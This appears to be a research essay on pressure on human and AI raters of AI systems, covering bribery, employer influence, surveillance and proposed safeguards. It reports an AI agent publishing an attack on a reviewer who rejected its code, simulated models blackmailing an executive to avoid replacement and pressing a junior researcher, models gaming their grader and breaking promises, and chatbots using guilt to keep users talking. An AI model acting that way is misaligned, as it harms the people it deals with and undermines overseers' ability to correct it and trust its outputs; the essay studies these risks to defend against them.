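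Judges from the same family as the model they assess raise a further doubt. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that when evaluators come largely from one family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic checks for one such bias by telling a judge that Claude wrote a transcript. When told this, Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour more leniently by 0.1 points out of 10. This bias is small on average, but the Claude judges that mislabelled refusals show that it could be much larger on particular subjects.

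Lynch and colleagues' results give a good reason to use judges from different developers. Most of the other developers' judges correctly labelled the transcripts that the Claude judges got wrong, so adding any one of those judges would have exposed the errors.

### The people who remain

In a mixed design, AI judges label everything and people check a sample. Suppose an AI judge approves 70% of 10,000 answers, and people independently rate a random 400 of them. On those 400, the judge approves 71% and the people approve 62%. The judge is nine points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected approval rate for all 10,000 is:

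70% − (71% − 62%) = 61%

If the judge and the people disagree on 15% of the sample, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for the 400 human ratings alone. Reaching 1.9 points without the AI judge would take about 660 human ratings. This is a modest reduction in the number of ratings needed, and it would be larger if the judge agreed with people more often.

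The correction fixes the average but leaves individual labels unchanged. It also makes each human label more valuable to a coercer, since each one stands for 25 answers. If he forces raters to change 20 of the 400 sampled ratings from "reject" to "approve", the estimate for the whole dataset rises by five percentage points. The raters who check AI judges therefore need more protection than ordinary raters had before, and the developer can afford it because there are fewer of them.

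People can also settle disputes between AI judges. A developer could have judges from two companies label every item, and send an item to a human panel if the judges disagree or either declines to label it. The panel would never see items on which both judges make the same mistake, so people would still have to check a random sample of the items on which the judges agree.

Rubric writers may be the most attractive targets, yet their work can be as insecure as any rater's. Longreads features a screenwriter, Fowler, who worked on seven projects for four platforms between February and April 2026 and lost each job abruptly. Someone in her position might accept a small bribe to slip a biased criterion into a rubric.

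AI judges can help catch a biased criterion in a rubric. Before adopting a revised rubric, the developer can have the same judge grade 1,000 old answers under both versions. If 40 verdicts change and 35 of them favour one company's product, someone should look closely at the new wording. A new rubric has no earlier version to compare it with, so two people with different employers could each write one, and a human panel could examine the answers that receive different grades under the two rubrics.

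## Who puts pressure on raters and people in similar jobs

Fake credentials and duress signals work best against outsiders, while secure contracts mainly help against employers. A developer with a limited budget therefore needs to know whether outsiders or employers put more pressure on raters.

For ordinary comparisons, employers are probably a greater danger than outsiders, because one hint from a manager can reach hundreds of raters. But there is little evidence about either. There appear to be no known, confirmed cases of an outsider bribing or threatening an AI rater to change a label. The evidence about outsiders comes from similar jobs, and most of the evidence about employers concerns pay, deadlines and surveillance rather than labels.

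### The bribery of Coinbase's support staff

The closest documented case involves customer support. Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, paid TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company, to have workers in Indore, India, answer customers' questions. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) describes how criminals bribed support agents to hand over customers' records. Other criminals then posed as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to transfer their cryptocurrency.

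Coinbase disclosed the theft in May 2025. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and the company expected it to cost between $180 million and $400 million. The thieves demanded $20 million to keep quiet, but Coinbase refused and offered the same sum for information about them. TaskUs had already laid off 226 people in Indore that January. In December, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

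A source told Weiss and Roberts that the agents earned $500 to $700 a month. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports that a lawsuit alleges the criminals paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account. One photo would have earned an agent about a third of a month's pay. Leaving aside conscience and the risk of prison, if losing her job would cost her two months' pay, or about $1,200, she could expect to profit from a photo as long as her chance of getting caught for it was below 17%.

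The parties disagree about when the scheme began and how far it spread. The lawsuit alleges that it began in September 2024, that team leaders and managers took part, and that one employee's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data. Coinbase dates the theft to late December. Some of the lawsuit's figures look high. It alleges the employee sometimes took 200 photos in a day, which at $200 each would have earned her $40,000, or more than five years' wages.

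If managers did take part, pressure from outsiders and pressure from employers can overlap. A criminal who bribes a rater's manager doesn't need to approach the rater, because the manager can pass on the criminal's order as an ordinary instruction.

TaskUs also sells human feedback. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists feedback on language models and adversarial testing among its AI services, which brought in about $213 million, or 18% of its $1.18 billion in service revenue. Nothing suggests that anyone has bribed its raters, but criminals could approach them the same way as its support agents.

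Thieves who bribe workers for bank records, which any fraudster can use, would have less reason to bribe raters, because a false label is useful only to someone who wants a particular model to change. The label may take months to affect the model, and the buyer may never know whether it made a difference. A more plausible briber is a company that wants chatbots to recommend its product, or a government that wants them to repeat its version of events.

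### Governments and relatives

Governments have recruited people inside technology companies. According to the US Department of Justice, a Saudi official gave Ahmad Abouammo, a manager at Twitter, a luxury watch and $200,000 in 2014 and 2015. In return, Abouammo looked up private information about critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Prosecutors also accused a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts, but he left for Saudi Arabia before they charged him.

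Abouammo sold information, as the support agents in Indore did. A case at Wikipedia is closer to rating, because the coercer wanted to change an editorial decision. In 2013 France's domestic intelligence agency wanted French Wikipedia to remove an article about a military radio station. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, refused without more information. The agency then summoned Rémi Mathis, a volunteer who could delete articles, and threatened to detain him unless he deleted this one. He deleted it and told the other volunteers why. One of them, in Switzerland, restored it, and for a time it was the most-read page on French Wikipedia.

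The agency failed because it had power over Mathis but not over his colleague in another country, which is a reason to draw panels of raters from several countries. But Wikipedia's deletions are public, so other volunteers could see what had happened. If someone forces a rater to approve an answer, the other raters on her panel normally can't see her label and have no reason to ask about it.

Outsiders can also be people the rater knows well. In the Boston voting study, 22% of participants had experienced coercion or vote buying or knew directly of a case. The study concerns elections and doesn't measure how often raters are pressured, but it suggests that much coercion never reaches a court or a newspaper, especially when it happens within a family. Many raters work at home, where a relative can watch the screen.

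### Buying an account instead of a rater

An outsider may be able to buy a rater's account instead of bribing or threatening anyone. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, with advertisements that promise buyers more than $1,000 a week. One advertisement showed the dashboard of Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI.

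People who buy rater accounts seem to want the wages, but someone who wanted to influence a model could buy them too. He would not have to rely on a rater who might report him or secretly disobey. If he bought several accounts, a panel that assumed each one belonged to a different person would count his vote several times.

Random assignment would still make this difficult on a large project. In a pool of 6,400 accounts, he would need about 1,200 to have a one in 20 chance of controlling a majority of any given five-person panel.

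### What raters report about their employers

Much of the evidence about employers comes from raters' own accounts. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA (a union for workers at Google's parent company) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and carried out 15 long interviews.

The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Of those surveyed, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. More than half of the workers with a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

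These conditions probably cause many honest errors. They also give employers more power over raters, though employers may not use it. The survey's main findings don't include how many workers had changed a label to please a manager.

Even if the sample had been random, the 87% figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to take part because a union helped run the survey.

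In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal estimates that Outlier pays about $4 an hour once unpaid work is included. Better-paid raters aren't necessarily more secure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes companies treating professionals as expendable even when they can earn $150 an hour or more training AI models.

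Rojas reported dismissals in 2025 at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. These too are evidence that the work is insecure, not that pressure changed the labels. If the company did fire people for complaining, it punished them for what they said about their jobs rather than for how they rated Google's answers.

The remaining raters might still have become more careful about giving unwelcome labels. The company could test this by having them re-rate items from before the dismissals.

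### What Scale AI can see

The strongest recent evidence about surveillance involves Outlier, an AI training platform. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the platform has more than 900,000 freelancers. noyb accuses the company of collecting large amounts of personal data and forcing workers to go through biometric identity checks to earn money.

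*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that researchers found up to 19 trackers on the platform and said some of the activity records could be turned into a replay of a work session. Four workers asked for copies of their data and, according to noyb, received no answer.

A research report published alongside the complaints draws on about 35 interviews in 13 European countries, 94 instruction manuals, and tests of 11 workers' browser traffic. These figures come from *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary written by ChatGPT. A sample this size can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is among 900,000 people.

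According to Outlier's policies, the company can take an image of a worker's screen about once a minute on monitored projects and sometimes record video. It normally deletes the images after seven days and can keep video for 90 days. If its software detects a problem, the company may suspend the worker's account or withhold pay, in severe cases after a single image.

Scale AI rejected noyb's allegations the day after the filing. It said that it discloses its practices, that workers agree to them, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure accurate pay. Workers themselves turn on the screen recording, and those who refuse can still work on other projects. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

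The market in stolen and rented accounts gives Scale AI a real reason to check who is working. But until the company deletes the images, a manager with access to them could check whether a rater had followed an improper order. The complaints do not allege that anyone at Scale AI has done this.

### Labels that raters did change

The clearest first-hand accounts of false labels come from contractors who spoke to Cox, and none of them described being pressured. One said they sometimes chose the worst answers as sabotage and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. Another, who worked on OpenAI's models, let an AI system help with the work and shared what they said was their dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

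This kind of cheating may be common. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". OpenAI's projects could include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said that its contracts forbid the use of AI and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Employers also influence labels openly, through their guidelines. In his report on Project Lily, Cox found that the guides for ChatGPT's raters tell them to mark down answers that flatter the user or make the chatbot sound human.

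Political instructions are more controversial. In February 2025 Business Insider reported that training documents at xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, told raters to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In Coyne's terms, this is an ordinary guideline if the raters are an extension of the company and xAI presents Grok's politics as its own choice. It would be pressure if xAI used the raters' labels as independent evidence that Grok is politically neutral. Either way, an employer can easily steer a whole workforce without bribes or threats, because following instructions is the raters' job.

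### A few bribes or one hint

The two sources of pressure differ in how often they could act, who would notice, and how many labels they could reach:

| | Outsiders | Employers and vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Cases in similar jobs, but no confirmed case among raters | Daily control over pay and tasks, but little evidence of improper orders about labels |
| Visibility | Perhaps only the rater knows | Many raters may know, but confidentiality agreements discourage them from talking |
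| Labels within reach | Those of raters whom the outsider can find | Potentially every label on a project |

The difference in reach matters a lot. Suppose five raters judge each of 1,000 answers, and the majority decides. The answers are such close calls that an honest rater has a 50% chance of approving each one.

If an outsider bribes one of the five raters on each of ten answers to approve it, an answer passes when at least two of the other four raters approve. This raises each answer's chance of approval from 50% to 11/16, or about 69%, so the outsider gains about two extra approvals across the ten answers.

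A manager instead hints to everyone that the client is unhappy with strict raters. This raises each rater's chance of approving from 50% to only 53%. The chance that a majority approves is then:

10 × 0.53³ × 0.47² + 5 × 0.53⁴ × 0.47 + 0.53⁵ ≈ 0.556

The manager gains about 56 extra approvals from one remark. Majority voting makes the effect larger, because a small shift in every rater's judgment shifts the verdict almost twice as much. Someone looking for a suspicious rater would find nobody whose labels stood out.

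To gain as many approvals, the outsider would have to buy about 300 labels on different answers. At the price alleged in the Coinbase case, this would cost $60,000, which a large company or a government could easily afford. Finding the right raters and keeping the scheme secret would be harder. If the labels came from 300 different people, and each had a 1% chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report would be 95%.

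These numbers are invented, and a hint might have no effect at all. They also describe a large project with close calls. When only a few people decide, as in a test of dangerous capabilities or the approval of a release, an outsider has far fewer people to influence. Their names may be public, and the outsider may be willing to spend far more on each of them than on an ordinary rater.

Employers also have a strong interest in those decisions, since a failed safety test can delay a product. It would therefore be unwise to treat either source of pressure on senior reviewers as minor. A developer with a large crowd of raters should prioritize protecting them from its own managers and its vendors' managers.

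### Why we might not hear about a bribed rater

The lack of known cases among raters is only weak evidence that outsiders leave them alone, because such cases would be harder to notice than the theft at Coinbase, where customers lost money and the thieves sent the company a ransom demand. A false label has no obvious victim, the rater has good reason to keep quiet, and a developer that finds the label will probably take it for an honest mistake.

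If each successful bribe had a 1% chance of becoming public, there could have been 69 successful bribes and still a 50% chance that we would have heard of none.

Pressure from employers should be easier to discover because many people receive the same instruction, and a journalist needs only one of them to talk. But when raters receive scores without explanations, they can't be sure whether anyone has pressured them, and they may mistake a vendor's justified rejection of their labels for pressure from an employer. We therefore can't compare the two sources of pressure just by counting news stories.

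### How to find out

Developers could start by requiring vendors to report every known attempt to influence a label. Each report would state who made the attempt, how many raters and labels it affected, and how the vendor found out. The reports should also cover failed attempts, since a rater who refused a bribe is more likely to mention it than one who accepted. Publishing the total number of raters and labels with the incidents would let researchers calculate how common such attempts are.

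Vendors would probably be more willing to report pressure from outsiders than pressure from their own managers. TaskUs and the lawyers suing it disagree about whether two employees or many more took part in the theft. Raters therefore need a way to report incidents directly to an independent body.

An anonymous survey would give a fairer comparison. A university could ask raters at several vendors two questions:

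- In the past year, has anyone at your company or its client pushed you to give a label you believed was wrong?
- In the past year, has anyone else done so?

The survey question needs careful wording, because asking about "pressure" in general would also pick up complaints about deadlines. The survey should also cover former raters, since those who refused an order may have lost their jobs.

Suppose 5% of raters would truthfully report pressure from employers and 1% from outsiders. If everyone answered honestly, surveying about 280 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the researchers protected raters with the random recording used in the Bangladesh study, randomizing each answer separately, they would need about 2,700. This is feasible for a workforce the size of NVIDIA's.

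Surveys can't show how much pressure changed the labels, so developers should also run an experiment. They could randomly choose half the raters on a project and guarantee them the same work and pay for three months, whatever their verdicts. Both groups would rate the same answers. If the raters with the guarantee rejected more of the developer's answers, but no more of its competitors', fear of the employer was probably affecting labels.

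The experiment would need enough raters that a few unusual people couldn't decide the result. With 5,000 independent labels in each group and an approval rate of around 70%, a difference of three percentage points would be more than three times its standard error. The developer would also have to keep its promise, including to raters whose verdicts it disliked, or raters would not believe its next one.

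Pressure from outsiders is harder to test for. A developer could tell raters that it will occasionally send them fake offers of money for a label, and ask them to report every offer they receive. This would show how many raters report a bribe, but not how often real bribes are offered. It might also deter real bribers, because raters couldn't be sure an offer wasn't a test.

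## Whether AI systems can pressure the people who judge them

Reviewers could face pressure from the AI system they are reviewing, as well as from outsiders and employers. In the best-known case, from February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a man who had rejected its code.

### The agent that attacked a reviewer

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post on his blog, The Shamblog, Scott Shambaugh describes how an AI agent called MJ Rathbun targeted him. Shambaugh is a volunteer who reviews changes to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts that programmers download about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model use a computer's programs and online accounts with little supervision.

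Matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands the change takes part. The agent submitted a small speed improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had written up the task to help beginners learn, and he closed the agent's request as a matter of routine. The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word blog post that accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later published an apology but left the original post online.

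The attack didn't change the decision. The volunteers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth adding, whoever wrote the code. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said he was never afraid, because he didn't think an unhinged person was behind the post. But he found that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. A reviewer more concerned about her reputation might have given in.

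The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" in fixing scientific software. The operator claimed to have mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when that instruction had appeared. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

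It is still unclear how much the agent did by itself. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an AI. Activity records on the blog show the account working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. A person could not have typed all that, but could have steered the agent for an hour or two. Outsiders have no logs beyond its public activity, and the operator may have invented the personality file. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and noted that many supposed bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were people.

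Even if the operator ordered the attack, the case matters for raters, because it would mean an outsider can intimidate a reviewer easily and anonymously. Either way, the pressure was public and aimed at one visible decision. The agent had access to the reviewer's identity, the time of the rejection of its code, and a place to publish, whereas most raters' names and labels are hidden from the AI systems they judge.

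Few similar cases are on record. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model pressured another real software maintainer during testing. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for intimidation (Matias, 2026).

### Blackmail in a simulated company

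AI models had made threats in simulations the year before. For *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had 16 leading models from several developers each manage email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers changed the prompt slightly.

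These figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only option. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, his superiors could not be reached, and his likely successors agreed with him. The misconduct disappeared when a model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

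Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. When the company's researchers trained a model on examples in which an AI system passed up similar chances to misbehave, its rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well.

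A score of zero doesn't prove that a model would never make a threat. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) warn in the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude why* that training on scenarios close to the test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some training of this kind. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

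An agent can also push someone towards a decision without threatening her. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at an AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. After managers dismissed its concerns and the system blocked its emails to outsiders, the assistant turned to a frightened junior researcher. It gave her evidence, promised that she wouldn't be alone if she acted, and helped her word a question about the result for a private channel shared with researchers at other AI companies. It also warned her that she could lose her job. A filter that looked only for threats would not have flagged any of this. Another AI system played the researcher, so the simulation can't show how a real employee would have reacted.

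### What conversation does to beliefs and actions

There is better evidence that AI systems can persuade real people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health, and worked as follows:

1. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy.
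2. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side.
3. In half of these conversations, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other half, it had instructions not to deceive the participant or invent facts.
4. Participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. They could, for example, sign a petition, or give up part of their bonus for a donation or a trial of a food supplement.

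The effects depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Effect of the conversations, compared with reading cards |
|---|---|
| Investment | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions, and more people staked bonus money on their choice |
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions, and more people were willing to sign a petition |
| Health | The manipulative version reversed more opinions, but the other version strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did |

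Participants in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for example, Indian participants were more likely to act, even though the conversations strengthened fewer of their opinions. A vendor that tests its American raters therefore can't assume the results apply to its raters in India.

More manipulation didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy conversations, it used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and 8.8% otherwise, yet the two versions had similar effects on participants' opinions and actions. Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more, but these correlations don't establish cause. For example, the model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a platform that counted emotional appeals would learn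 little about which answers had swayed its raters.

The studies show that a model can influence people when someone instructs it to, but not that models do this to raters without instructions. Participants were also deciding about policies, funds and supplements, whereas a rater judges the model's answer and may read it more sceptically.

### Chatbots that don't want to say goodbye

Some commercial chatbots already use emotional pressure. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had an AI model pose as a user of six popular companion apps and say goodbye 200 times on each. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as "You're leaving already?" The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, so such pressure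 is avoidable in companion chatbots.

The team then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, each participant said goodbye and received one of six replies. People who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those whose chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of this effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other tactics. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people kept writing.

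Many participants were polite to the chatbot even when it was rude. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about 43% answered courteously, although three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A rater might likewise feel awkward about giving a friendly chatbot a low score.

But tactics that keep someone in a conversation don't necessarily earn better ratings. In a later experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it, especially when the language was needy or controlling. Crude emotional pressure could therefore lower a model's ratings, and training on those ratings would then discourage such pressure. Subtle flattery is harder to deal with because the rater may not resent it.

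### Models that reason about their grader

Research from 2023 linked training on human approval to models that flatter and mislead their evaluators. By 2026, researchers were measuring whether models adapt to the grader itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this for OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They give an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

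To measure this tendency, the team trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The team then calculated:

grader gap = share of the first copy's programs in the style − share of the second copy's programs in the style

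If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the company's leaders.

The team applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the model's responses to other authorities changed much less. The model's honesty also came to depend on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it had learned about the grader's preferences than it had early in training.

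These were unfinished models with artificial beliefs, and no human raters took part. The results still suggest that a model can adapt its answers to a grader's tastes without knowing who the grader is.

### Why secrecy stops threats but not deception

To threaten a rater effectively, an AI system needs a way to reach her, something she fears, and a way to see what she decides. The AI system in the blackmail simulation had all three. If nobody can prove what rating she gave, neither an AI system nor a human coercer can tell whether she obeyed.

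Secrecy offers much less protection to someone who approves an agent's payments or code changes. The agent learns her decision immediately, and it may also have access to her email. An agent could also help a person threaten her. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file so that a user could blackmail a board member over a vote.

Flattery and deception need none of this, because they work as soon as the rater reads the answer. Training can then spread whatever works, even if every individual label stays secret. Suppose 1% of a model's answers cite an invented study, and raters prefer these answers 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score them higher by:

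ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

In the same idealised training that turned a small effect of strain into a large one, with λ = 0.1, the odds that the model produces such an answer grow by a factor of:

exp(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 57

The share of answers with an invented study then rises from 1% to about 37%. This increase doesn't require the model to have any rater's name or a plan to deceive anyone. Hiding labels doesn't prevent it, because the developer has to use the labels for training.

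### Defences for each kind of pressure

Developers therefore need different defences against threats and against misleading answers:

| Defence | Against threats | Against flattery and deception | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the rater's identity | Strong, because the AI system doesn't know whom to threaten | Weak, because most false claims work on anyone | Raters can't mention personal details in their prompts |
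| Give the AI system no open channel to the rater | Strong, because it can't contact her outside the task | None, because she still reads its answers | Some agents need internet access for their work |
| Have raters judge fixed transcripts | Moderate, because the system can't respond to her | Partial, because it can't adapt to her doubts | Raters can't ask follow-up questions |
| Rotate raters | Moderate, because it has less time to learn about any one person | Partial, because it can't build a relationship | New raters need time to learn the task |
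| Add a second rater who sees only the evidence | Partial, because it would have to threaten both | Strong, if independent evidence exists | Each item needs more work |

An AI office assistant that reads company email could identify its reviewer from a calendar invitation, even if her name has been removed from the rating screen. To hide her identity, the developer should also keep all correspondence about the review in a system that the assistant can't read. This might also prevent appeals tailored to her personality, though Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about how much tailoring adds to persuasion.

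An agent under review also shouldn't be able to publish or message anyone outside the task until the review is over. The agent MJ Rathbun could do both. Blocking an agent doesn't stop its operator, so people who review outside contributions need a way to make decisions in a team's name.

One person can talk to the model and another can rate the saved transcript. The DeepMind studies offer some support for this, since cards persuaded fewer people than live conversation on policy and investment. But the cards also contained different arguments from the conversations, so we can't tell whether people responded to the exchange itself or to what the model wrote. If they responded mainly to the arguments, a saved transcript would be almost as persuasive as a live chat.

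A second rater is most useful when she doesn't read the AI system's argument. For example, if an answer recommends a herbal supplement to someone on blood thinners and cites a clinical trial that never took place, she would see only the user's question, the claim that the supplement is safe, and the results of someone else's search for trials. In a code review, she would see the change and the results of independent tests, but not the agent's summary.

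Suppose the first rater accepts 40 out of 100 false claims and the second accepts 10. If their mistakes are unrelated and the platform requires both to approve, 4 false claims get through. But if the second rater reads the same persuasive answer and makes the same mistakes as the first, all 40 could get through.

The AI system under review must not choose the evidence, or it could mislead the second rater by leaving things out. An AI judge could do some of the checking, though other AI systems can pressure AI judges too. For questions of taste, such as whether an answer is warm enough, there may be no separate evidence to show the second rater.

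### A trial with working raters

None of these experiments measured whether an AI system changed the labels of people doing ordinary rating work. A developer could find out by giving working raters pairs of answers for which experts, after checking the evidence, agree on the better one. It would then randomly assign the raters to five groups:

- **Neutral text:** they read both answers in plain language.
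- **Ordinary chat:** they discuss the answers with a model that has no hidden goal.
- **Persuasive chat:** they discuss the answers with a model that has a hidden goal of winning approval for the worse one.
- **Replay:** they read a saved transcript of someone else's persuasive chat.
- **Evidence only:** they see the competing claims and independent evidence, but none of the model's arguments.

The developer would compare how often each group chose the worse answer. The difference between the persuasive chat and replay groups would show how much the model gains from responding to the rater, which the DeepMind studies couldn't isolate. The ordinary chat group would show whether models mislead raters when nobody tells them to.

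Suppose raters choose the worse answer in 20% of labels with neutral text and 25% after a persuasive chat. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the developer would need about 1,100 independent labels in each group. If each rater gave 20 labels, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same rater, the developer would need about 160 raters per group, or 800 in all. That is an eighth of the workforce behind NVIDIA's dataset. The trial should cover several subjects and countries, and the developer should repeat it with new models.

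Raters should work under their usual deadlines, but their results shouldn't affect their pay or quality scores. The developer would have to keep the labels out of training and explain the deception afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues explained theirs with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

Testing threats on real raters would be wrong, but a developer can test its own system with a fictional reviewer. It could plant an embarrassing secret about her in the company's files and check whether an agent can identify her, contact her or learn her verdict. If the agent can do all three, the developer should fix the access rules, even if the model never attempts blackmail in tests.

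The trial's results would help the developer choose a defence against persuasion. If live chats mislead raters much more than replays do, it should switch to fixed transcripts. If replays are just as misleading, it should spend the money on second raters who see only the evidence. If neither misleads raters more than neutral text does, it should spend more of the budget on protecting raters from pressure by employers, at least until the next model arrives.

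## Whether ratings can be both secret and accountable

A developer needs to know which labels came from the same rater. Otherwise it can't tell a careful rater from one who guesses, and an auditor can't notice that someone's standards changed overnight. The rater's employer also needs a record of her work so it can pay her. A coercer wants much the same information, because it would show him whether she obeyed.

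The conflict between secrecy and accountability is limited, because a label is linked to an account and the account is separately linked to a person. Quality checks require only the first link and payroll only the second, but a coercer needs both to find out how a particular rater judged an answer. If two organisations hold one link each, both can do their work, and neither can reveal a particular rater's judgements on its own.

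Dividing the records protects a rater from people who want to look up her labels. But she still knows how she rated, and someone can bribe her to photograph her screen or force her to show her labels.

### What raters owe that voters don't

Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, define ballot secrecy so strictly that not even an election's organisers can see how anyone voted. They also want anyone to be able to check that the result matches the ballots. Cryptography can provide both because the check covers only the count, not whether voters chose well.

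Unlike a voter, a rater owes her employer careful work. Careless labels are useless even when counted perfectly, so someone has to judge the labels and, indirectly, the raters. An election counts each ballot once, but a developer may reuse a label for years and collect thousands more from the same rater, until her habits become recognisable. Her employer also pays her and decides whether she can work again, while an election authority has no such power over voters.

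Peer review is a closer match, because its organisers know who the reviewers are and judge their work, while authors don't know who reviewed their papers. On November 27, 2025, ICLR, a leading AI conference, learned of a bug in OpenReview, the platform that handles its reviews. Someone had used the bug to collect the names of authors, reviewers and supervising "area chairs" for more than 10,000 papers. Outsiders then harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered several of them bribes.

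The organisers froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion began. In a retrospective, ICLR reported that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it can't show whether pressure changed the result for particular papers.

*Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) reports that some people responded to the OpenReview leak by calling for fully open review. Openness would leave no names to leak, but it would also let anyone check whether a reviewer had obeyed someone's demands. A better remedy would address OpenReview's practice of holding names and reviews together, which allowed one bug to expose both.

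### Hiding names from the people who see labels

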